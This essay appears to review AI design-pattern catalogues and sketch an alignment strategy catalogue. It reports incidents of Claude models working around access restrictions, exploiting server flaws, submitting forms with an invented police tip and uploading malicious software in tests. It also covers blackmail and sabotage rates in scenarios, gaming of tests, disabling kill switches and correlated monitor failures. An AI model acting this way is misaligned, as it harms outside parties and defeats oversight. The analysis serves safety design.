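*Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) collects 14 design patterns from the research literature and arranges them by when they take effect in a system's life. For example, a "bill of materials" lists the system's components before anyone uses it, and an "ethical black box" records what the system does so that investigators can examine an accident.

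The group's main catalogue, *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), is broader. It draws on 205 academic works and 69 items from companies, governments and other organisations, found in searches up to July 2022. According to *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023), the catalogue had 63 patterns by January 2023: 24 for governance, 17 for the development process and 22 for the product.

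This is a better balance than in the main privacy library, which has little on enforcing policies or demonstrating compliance. But developers can't use some of the governance patterns. The first, for example, is for governments to regulate AI, and one of its drawbacks is that laws take a long time to pass.

### The AI mode switcher

The AI mode switcher is one of the product patterns closest to alignment. Every designer of an AI system has to choose when the AI should decide and when a person should. The designer often can't know this in advance, so the pattern lets the user or operator choose while the system is running.

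Lu and colleagues describe several mechanisms that a designer can combine:

- controls for turning the AI component on and off
- a kill switch, which shuts the component down at once and may also disconnect it from the internet
- a way for a human expert to approve or override a decision, such as a navigation system's choice of route
- a fallback, which returns the system to its state before the AI acted
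- a built-in guard, which lets the AI run only in predefined conditions
- a channel for reporting failures and near misses

The pattern's known uses include Tesla's driver assistance and a driverless minibus from the Chinese company Baidu, in which a staff member can take over by braking. The benefits are greater trust and more power for people to contest what the system does. The drawbacks listed in the 2021 version are extra development work and limited use in systems that act in near real time. The second drawback is somewhat at odds with that version's known uses, which are all vehicles.

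The pattern has more serious drawbacks that the catalogue doesn't mention. A fallback can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it can't unsend an email. The switch may also fail. One of the 21 interviewees, discussing autonomous drones, asked what happens if the remote pilot flicks the switch and the drone doesn't react, perhaps because the radio link has failed.

The pattern also assumes that the AI stays off once someone turns it off. If an agent can write code and change settings, its designer must also prevent it from disabling the switch, and the published description contains no guidance on this.

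### Patterns for AI agents

Later catalogues focus on agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024), also from Data61, presents 18 patterns. The team started from a review of 57 studies, then looked for examples in real products.

They also provide a decision model, a chart that compares the strengths and drawbacks of alternative patterns. For instance, an agent can ask its language model for a whole plan in a single query, which is cheaper, or query it at every step, which makes the reasoning more reliable. Privacy engineers rarely got this kind of help with choosing patterns from their libraries.

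The entries are less thorough about failure. One pattern, "multimodal guardrails", uses filters to check everything that goes into and comes out of the model. Liu and colleagues name three existing products that do this and list two drawbacks, the cost and the difficulty of explaining the filters' decisions. They omit the obvious drawback that a filter can miss a harmful answer or block a harmless one.

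Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Design Patterns*, object that the Data61 agent catalogue mostly collects features that people have already built. They think many of its patterns offer a choice between components without explaining how the components should work together. They start instead from a theory that divides an agent into five subsystems: reasoning, perception, action, learning and communication with other agents. They derive 12 patterns from this theory and the literature.

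One of the 12 patterns, "Controller", is about alignment. It continuously monitors the agent's behaviour and tries to keep it in line with ethical principles. To demonstrate the catalogue, Dao and colleagues analyse ReAct, a design in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. Their written recommendations for improving ReAct name six of the patterns, but not Controller. They describe the framework as mainly conceptual and haven't yet measured whether the patterns improve anything.

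Dao and colleagues also describe six security patterns that Luca Beurer-Kellner and others published in 2025. All six address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in text it will read. The patterns limit what the agent can do and partly isolate untrusted text from whatever decides the agent's next step. This is close to what privacy engineers would call protection by construction, whereas Controller monitors the agent's conduct.

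Two other catalogues are larger. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) sorts 46 patterns into three tiers by how independently the agents act and how they coordinate. Its case study is a system for clinical trial matching. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) places 28 patterns in a grid of seven kinds of cognitive function and six ways of organising the work. In its evaluation, the same patterns led to different designs in four fields, which suggests that the catalogue is flexible but doesn't show that the designs are good.

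### Lists of measures against AI risk

Other catalogues include any measure that might reduce a risk from AI, even those that only managers or regulators can take. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), from MIT, lists 831 measures extracted from 13 widely discussed documents, including a draft of the EU's code of practice and a Californian bill. It sorts all but 16 of them into four categories and 23 subcategories. Operational processes such as testing account for 295, governance for 248, transparency for 171, and technical and security measures for 101.

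Two documents, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 entries, so the totals depend a lot on how finely those two documents divide their advice. Saeri and colleagues also found that many measures don't specify which risk they address, and that people use terms such as "red teaming" for quite different activities. The researchers did not evaluate the measures' effectiveness, costs or interactions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* offers the same 831 entries online as a "living database".

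The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* in 2025. The report gives an overview of measures that the Forum's members use or are researching. It also documents each measure's known limitations, which makes it more useful than a list of benefits would be. It covers changes to a model or to the system around it, but not broader matters such as safety culture. Because some of the measures are still being researched, a developer can't assume that another company relies on all of them.

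| Catalogue | Source of entries | Intended user | Evidence that it helps | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (main catalogue) | Research literature and industry practice | Regulators, managers and developers | Examples of use; tests planned | September 2023 |
| Liu and colleagues | Research literature and existing products | Software architects and developers | Examples of use | November 2024 |
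| Dao and colleagues | System theory and research literature | Researchers and engineers | Analysis of one agent design on paper | January 2026 |
| *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* | Builds on earlier classifications of agents | Designers of agent systems | One case study | January 2026 |
| *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* | Grid of functions and structures | Designers of agent systems | Comparison of designs in four fields | May 2026 |
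| Saeri and colleagues | 13 policy, standards and research documents | Developers, regulators and auditors | None | December 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members' practice and research | Developers of advanced models | Known limitations of the measures | June 2025 |

None of the catalogues in the table seems to start from a record of incidents. They draw less on law than Hoepman did, although the MIT list includes some measures from legislation.

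### Adoption and effect

No published study appears to have given one of these catalogues to some AI developers and not others, then compared the systems they built. In privacy engineering, Perera and colleagues at least compared engineers' designs from before and after the engineers saw the guidelines.

Al Harbi, Tidjon and Khomh (2023) thought the Data61 collection lacked patterns for some ethical principles, so in *Responsible Design Patterns for Machine Learning Pipelines* they proposed several more, including one called "ethical drift detection". They then surveyed outside experts in AI ethics and data, and treat the answers as evidence that their framework is effective. An expert's approval is a reason to try a pattern, but it doesn't show what happens when a team uses it.

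In their 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues said they planned to test the main catalogue's usefulness and effectiveness in industrial projects. In the paper on financial chatbots, members of the group that wrote the catalogue apply it to a realistic problem. Other developers might find the catalogue much harder to use.

A testimonial on the MIT AI Risk Repository's website offers a little evidence of adoption. In it, Ian Eisenberg, head of AI at the governance company Credo AI, says the MIT taxonomy informed how the company organised its own controls. However, Eisenberg is also first author on one of the 13 documents used to build the taxonomy. That document supplied 42 of the taxonomy's measures, so Credo AI was partly drawing on its own list.

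Developers' published commitments also suggest what they have adopted. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counts the elements that appear in companies' safety policies. Twelve policies include safeguards for deployed models, 11 include protection against theft of the model, and nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Developers agree on some broad headings, but a written commitment doesn't prove that a company has carried it out, and the count doesn't show whether any catalogue influenced the policies.

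### How much of this concerns alignment?

Most of these catalogues would give a developer little help with alignment. The Data61 template from 2021 has a field called "alignment", but it records how relevant a pattern is to each ethics principle, such as fairness or privacy.

The Data61 group also excluded work that dealt only with algorithms from its main catalogue. That was reasonable, since the group thought algorithms already received too much attention compared with the systems around them, but it excluded much of the research on training models to behave as intended. The search for sources ended four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the catalogue misses nearly everything developers have learned from the models people use today.

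Of the 14 product patterns in the main paper, about four directly concern whether an AI behaves as intended. They are the mode switcher, a sandbox that isolates an AI component, a validator that monitors its results, and an "incentive registry" that records rewards for good behaviour. The registry is the closest to training, but neither of its two known uses rewards an AI. One encourages academics to share their research, and the other rewards participants who contribute honestly to a shared training project. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ethical behaviour is hard to measure and therefore hard to reward. They don't mention that an AI may learn to earn the reward without behaving well, as when a coding model alters the tests it is supposed to pass.

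The agent catalogues do somewhat better. Roughly six of the 18 patterns from Liu and colleagues help an agent do what its user wants, for example by clarifying the goal or asking a person to review the plan. But all of them take the underlying model as given, so they can't help a developer who is still training one. The Frontier Model Forum's report is probably more relevant, because it covers the models themselves and the risks it covers include advanced autonomous behaviour, such as AI systems that improve themselves. It also covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, which is a different problem.

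Only nine of the 831 measures in the MIT database fall under "model alignment", and they come from five of the 13 documents. A broader definition could also include the 38 measures for constraining models and the 50 for monitoring them after release, for a total of 97, or about 12%. However, many of those measures are meant to stop people from misusing a model.

Saeri and colleagues rightly warn that the number of entries doesn't measure a topic's importance, and a single entry on alignment could stand for hundreds of research papers. But an entry can be very vague. One source document lists "implement AI alignment validation system" as its response to the risk of an AI pursuing its own goals. An engineer would still have to work out what to validate and how.

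## What an alignment design catalogue could look like, and where the comparison with privacy fails

Existing AI catalogues offer little on alignment, so the easiest way to judge a catalogue of alignment strategies is to sketch one. Hoepman derived his eight privacy strategies from legal duties and a simple model of a database, and a designer can follow similar steps for an AI model. The sketch below is only an illustration. No developer uses it, and nobody has tested whether it helps.

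### From a specification to six strategies

Hoepman started from data protection law. No law sets out in comparable detail how an AI model should behave, so the closest substitute is the specification that a developer publishes, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Much simplified, five of its demands matter for a model that acts on the internet. Claude should:

- help people with legitimate tasks
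- stay within the limits that the people in charge have set
- avoid harming others
- be honest about what it has done
- leave humans able to oversee and correct it

Hoepman then dropped every duty that system design can't affect. Doing the same for alignment excludes some large questions, such as whether the company should build the model at all and whether the specification contains the right values. Designers couldn't use an alignment catalogue to settle these questions, just as they couldn't use Hoepman's list to settle whether a country should have a contact-tracing app.

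He modelled a computer system as a table with people as rows. An AI system is better modelled as a series of stages in which the developer collects training data, trains the model, grants it access to tools and networks, deploys it, and reviews what it did. Six strategies come from asking what a designer could change at each stage to make the five demands more likely to hold.

| Stage | Strategy | Tactics |
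|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teach: give the model material on how to behave | Explain (include the reasons for good behaviour); isolate (keep dangerous knowledge in parts of the model that the developer can switch off) |
| Training | Reward: reinforce the intended behaviour | Vary (train in many kinds of situation); repair (fix training tasks that reward misbehaviour) |
| Granted access | Limit: grant only the access a task needs | Exclude (leave out tools and networks); contain (run the model in an isolated environment) |
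| Deployment | Assign: make somebody responsible for the safety of the whole system | Appoint (name a person or agent with the authority to fix problems); specify (write down the safety requirements before work starts) |
| Deployment | Interrupt: stop a harmful action before it takes effect | Block (refuse the action automatically); escalate (ask a person) |
| Review | Inspect: check what the model did | Scan (search the records of its actions); disclose (tell the people affected) |

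Some of these fit poorly under their headings. For example, isolating knowledge, which Anthropic's alignment researchers have studied as "modular pretraining", limits a model as much as it teaches it.

Hoepman checked his list by replacing the table with a stream of data. We can check this list in a similar way by replacing the developer with a firm that rents another company's model. The firm usually can't do much to retrain the model, so it mostly loses "teach" and "reward", but it can still use the other four strategies.

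Hoepman also checked that every legal requirement had a strategy to cover it. Each of the five demands has a strategy too, though this check is as circular as his. Examining what a strategy leaves out is more useful. Cutting a model off from the internet, an example of "limit", prevents many kinds of harm but doesn't make the model honest, because it can still misreport its results to the person who set the task. Honesty depends mostly on training and inspection.

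The derivation also has a gap that Hoepman's did not. Data protection law binds organisations, so his sources included duties to report breaches and prove compliance, but a specification mainly covers the model's conduct. The "disclose" tactic hardly follows from the five demands. It is in the table because website owners need to know when a model has misused their site.

### Working through the October 2026 incidents

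Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of thing that Claude did on the internet and shouldn't have:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages

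In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Claude's submissions included an invented tip to the police. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

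The next table applies the six strategies to this case. The last column gives a claim that the evidence could support in a safety case.

| Strategy | What it would have prompted | Evidence that it worked | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach | Write training material on what to do when the rules make a task impossible | Fewer workarounds in tests unlike the training material | The model rarely works around restrictions |
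| Reward | Look for training tasks in which a workaround earned a reward | Fewer workarounds in a model trained on the repaired tasks than in one trained on the originals | Training does not encourage workarounds |
| Limit | Ask why each evaluation needs the live internet | Skilled testers fail to reach outside systems, and connection records show no traffic | The model can't affect outside websites during evaluations |
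| Assign | Name someone to approve the access settings of each evaluation | Fewer unsafe settings where someone has this job | Somebody with authority checks access before each evaluation |
| Interrupt | Check each form or outside command before it goes through | The share of planted harmful actions that it stops, and of harmless ones that it stops by mistake | The system would stop a harmful action in time |
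| Inspect | Search past transcripts for similar behaviour | The share of planted cases that reviewers find, and how quickly | The developer would notice an incident soon |

These are narrow claims. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Evidence that a model can't reach outside websites during tests would support one small part of such an argument, but not the parts about ordinary use, where people want the model to have web access.

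"Limit" would probably have helped most. A team working through the list would have had to justify using the live internet, and for many tests a stored copy of some web pages might have been enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and in nine of the 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute has since dropped the practice.

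A developer also needs evidence that its limits are in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors searched transcripts of recent evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox to reach unauthorized systems. They did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none of these compromised an outside system. This is decent evidence that the sandbox held in those runs, but a safety case would also need to show that every evaluation runs inside a sandbox.

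Four earlier incidents show why. In each, an outside partner had built a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic assessed these incidents in September 2026 and concluded that they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The search for those incidents also offers a lesson about "inspect". In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a batch of transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic can now claim with more confidence that it would notice an incident, but a reviewer might well have accepted the same claim in July,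 based on a search that had missed one.

All of this is easier to see in hindsight, just as Rubinstein and Good could easily find principles that would have prevented known privacy incidents. Anthropic's engineers knew they could disconnect a test from the internet, and the company came up with most of these measures without a catalogue. At best, a catalogue would have prompted someone to ask the question earlier.

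### Access is easier to reason about than training

Limiting what a model can access is the closest thing in alignment to data minimisation. A model can't submit a form on a website it can't reach, just as nobody can steal data that a company never collected. The protection comes from how the system is built, so a designer can work out most of its effect before running anything. Like data minimisation, it fails if someone sets it up wrongly, and it isn't an option when the job requires the access, such as when an assistant has to book train tickets.

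Training measures are different, because nobody can tell from a description how well one will work. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime in fictional scenarios that tempted it to do so. The obvious method was to train the model on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. They tried several training datasets on Claude Sonnet 4, measuring their size in tokens (words or pieces of words).

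| Training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| A similar amount, with more ethical reasoning in the AI's answers | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people on ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution | 19% |

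The AI behaved well in every example in the second row, but these examples hardly helped. Adding the reasons for the good behaviour helped much more. The advice data worked as well as a set of data about temptations 28 times its size, even though in the advice data a human user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many just described difficult conversations.

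Training directly on cases like the test was inefficient and, worse, improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer who uses this method can therefore make the test less reliable without fixing the model.

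An engineer who reads the privacy entry "store an age band instead of a date of birth" knows what will happen. They couldn't predict the result from an alignment entry such as "train the model on examples of good behaviour", which would cover both the data set that left misbehaviour at 15% and the one that cut it to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that other companies may get different results, because their models and training differ, and say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

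Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the team that studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, Lindsey stated that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the obvious method generalised badly and that better ones exist, but they tested these on a limited set of scenarios and did not expect them to be sufficient. They wrote that Anthropic had used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. Later models still attacked real systems during tests. Nobody knows how those models would have behaved without the training, so the attacks don't prove it useless, but they are a good reason not to base a safety case on it.

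The best defence of a catalogue is that some privacy measures are unpredictable too. Whether a consent notice protects anyone depends on how people react to it, which designers have to test. Entries for training measures would need to add what data the developer used, on which model, and how the result held up on tests that didn't resemble the training. Kutasov and colleagues have already published enough to fill in one such entry, while most privacy patterns have less published evidence behind them.

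### A measure whose effect somebody measured

The list's organisational measures include making somebody responsible, but there is little evidence that this works in privacy. Prybylo and colleagues found no significant link between a company's number of breaches and whether it had a privacy officer. Such measures are much easier to test with AI agents, because a researcher can run the same team thirty times with one instruction changed.

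*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this. In one task, AI agents had to write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget would pay for treating only 14, so the agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

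Either a single agent did the whole job, or a team did, with a project manager dividing the work into eight parts and giving each to a different coder. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. On Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points on Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about 5 on Opus 4.1 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6.

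Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They estimated, across all five models, how much more each arrangement caught than the ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 |
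| Team with both a specification and a lead | 32 |

Having the coders or the manager review each piece of work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. This is surprising, because most engineers would suggest review first.

The explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, so they were less likely to see that it would miss patients. When they did see this, they were less likely to fix it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The written specification apparently made each agent more cautious, but it didn't make agents test more.

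This evidence is limited. All the models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model judged the agents' behavior knowing how each run had turned out. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the team on Mythos Preview was only 3 points worse than a single agent, while the other teams were 12 to 17 points worse. The combined measure narrowed the gap on Opus 4.6 to 8 points. Matching a single agent is a modest target, since a single agent can also behave badly.

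Even so, the study contains nearly everything a catalogue entry would need:

| Field | Entry for "safety lead" |
|---|---|
| Context | Several AI agents build one system, each responsible for a part |
| Problem | No agent checks whether the whole system is safe |
| Forces | Agents should mostly keep to their assigned tasks, because an agent that exceeds them can also do damage |
| Solution | Make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, and let it change any file |
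| Works best with | A written safety specification, shared before work starts |
| Drawback | One agent receives broader access than its own part of the work requires |
| Measured effect | 26 points more sepsis cases caught than by an ordinary team, or 32 with the specification |
| Limits of the evidence | Claude models only; results on a second task were weaker |

The drawback row follows from the design of the experiment and shows why a catalogue should link its entries. A designer following "assign" would give one agent authority over everything, which conflicts with the advice in "limit" to give each agent as little access as possible. The privacy library's unlinked entries on photo locations have the same problem.

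### Tests that models recognise and measures that fail together

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a database contains the same records whether or not an auditor is looking. After the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers download from. In a related exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But when the company replayed the incident itself, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The replay therefore doesn't show how often they would do the same to a real target.

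The problem affects "teach" and "reward" most, because the evidence for both comes from watching the model behave. Evidence for "limit" is more reliable, as long as the testers try hard to break out themselves and don't rely only on the model to try. The best reply to the objection is therefore to use evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model, such as connection records, the contents of the training data, and transcripts from real use. Lindsey's team wants to add direct inspection of a model's internal activity, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. In the September assessment, this kind of inspection only "weakly" suggested that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state, so it can't yet support much of a safety case.

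Privacy has this problem too, because its process strategies have always depended on conduct that someone may stage for the auditor. Staff can tidy up before an inspection, and a company's procedures can look better on its internal wiki than they are in practice.

Adding more measures helps less if they fail for the same reason. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1) will get past both. If they make the same mistakes, 10% will, and the second monitor adds nothing. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads such reasoning, the monitor treated this claim as true and would have missed the incident, so the same error would have defeated both the model's own restraint and the check on it.

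A catalogue could make this worse by encouraging teams to count measures, but it could also help if each entry listed what the measure relies on. The entry for the monitor would show that it relies on the model's reasoning being accurate, and a designer would then look for a second check that doesn't. Anthropic had such checks in its live blocking monitors, which act before a harmful step takes effect and reliably caught the behaviour in later tests. Privacy engineers know the same problem of shared weaknesses from ordinary security, where an attacker who steals an administrator's password may defeat both the encryption and the access rules.

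### Who would use it, and for how long

In the experiment by Perera and colleagues, a list helped engineers who had hardly thought about privacy. A few AI laboratories train the most capable models, and their alignment teams include people who invented the measures a catalogue would list. These teams would learn much less from a list than a software engineer designing a park app would.

But many more companies build agents on models that someone else trained. Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a law journal blog post separate from the study of AI teams, describes systems in which a main agent divides up a request and passes the parts to specialised agents, often built by different companies. A travel firm that assembles such a system probably has no alignment team. It can't do much about the training, but it can decide which agent may spend money, who is responsible for the whole booking, and which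 actions need a customer's approval. Companies like this are a much larger audience for a catalogue, and their needs are closer to those of the engineers in the privacy experiments.

The laboratories may also need reminders more than new ideas. The mistake behind the four cybersecurity incidents was an open network connection, which would take little new research to prevent.

Any catalogue of alignment measures will age quickly. Kutasov and colleagues did much of their work on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and suggest that some of the techniques may stop working as models improve. Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend in the gap between teams and single agents, so a company can't assume that a measure tested on one model will work as well on the next. By the time their study came out in November 2026, Anthropic had moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2.

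Dates and a procedure for retiring entries would deal with some of this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the company's former safety goals with their wording, target dates and outcomes. One goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of January 2027, was to build an internal system that could match outside testers at finding ways past the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026 and took it off the current list on 19 October. The main privacy library doesn't date its entries. Broad strategies should also last longer than tactics. The strategy "Limit" will make sense for as long as models need permissions, whereas a recipe for training data may not work for the next model.

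A more basic difference is that alignment has no settled legal standard. Hoepman could tie each privacy strategy to a legal duty that European companies already had or soon would have. An AI specification is one company's document, and the company can rewrite it. American law on advanced AI was still in dispute in late 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not sure that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anita Srinivasan argues that the emerging liability rules for AI agents assume an agent working alone, which is no longer how companies use them.

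This matters for funding as well as for theory, because managers pay for what the law requires. Yet Hoepman worked partly from a draft of the GDPR, before the law was settled. An alignment catalogue could likewise start from the demands that several developers' specifications share, and revise them when legislators act. Like the privacy lists, it couldn't guarantee that a company following it would stay out of court.

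### Three ways to organise the work

Instead of a short catalogue like the one above, researchers could develop a library of patterns for safety cases, or a method that starts from threats and has no fixed list of measures.

| | Catalogue for designers | Patterns for safety cases | Threat-first method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The stages of building and using a system | A claim that a reviewer has to judge | The ways this system could cause harm |
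| What it produces | Options to consider | An argument, with its evidence and doubts | A ranked list of threats and responses |
| In the October case | "Does this evaluation need the live internet?" | "What would show that the model can't reach outside sites?" | "What will the model do when a site refuses it?" |
| Likely failure | The team adopts listed measures that it doesn't need | The team fills in the boxes for a system it already believes is safe | The team misses a threat that nobody imagined |

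The threat-first method looks like the best starting point for a laboratory with a new model, because new models fail in new ways and a list can only contain responses to failures that someone has already seen. Privacy regulators also asked for this method, since a missing or weak risk assessment was the fault they found most often. Real cases can make the threats less abstract. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records, hiding changes to code and mislabelling transcripts, partly so that other developers can measure similar failures and design safeguards for them.

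However, the September assessment includes an example of the method failing. Anthropic's testing before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Nobody had thought of such an exercise, so nobody knew how the models would behave in one. A designer who routinely checked every evaluation's network connection could have prevented the incidents without imagining that exercise. This is the main argument for having a list, even at a laboratory full of experts, though the list could be very short.

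A catalogue seems more useful to firms that build on other companies' models than to laboratories. Most of these firms will face similar choices about permissions, approvals and responsibility, and few can afford an original threat analysis for every product. They would need only the four strategies that don't involve training, with entries as specific as the one for the safety lead. The danger is having too many measures, a problem the Cardiff researchers ran into when they found 41 privacy patterns for an app that finds parked cars. A firm that adds every measure to every agent will make its product slow and annoying, and may then switch the measures off.

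Patterns for safety cases don't compete with either of these, because they serve a different reader. A designer deciding whether to cut off internet access needs to know what the test will lose, while a reviewer of the finished system needs to know who checked the connection, how, and whether an outside partner could have set it up differently. A single entry written for both would probably serve the designer and leave the reviewer with a list of measures but no reason to believe they worked.

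Incident reports may be the best raw material for these patterns. The safety-case patterns from Lee and colleagues have no field for how an argument can fail. But a pattern for the claim "the model can't reach outside systems during evaluations" could already list several failures that have happened: a partner's configuration mistake, a standard practice that nobody questioned, and a records search that missed a batch. A reviewer could ask the developer about each one and ask to see the evidence.
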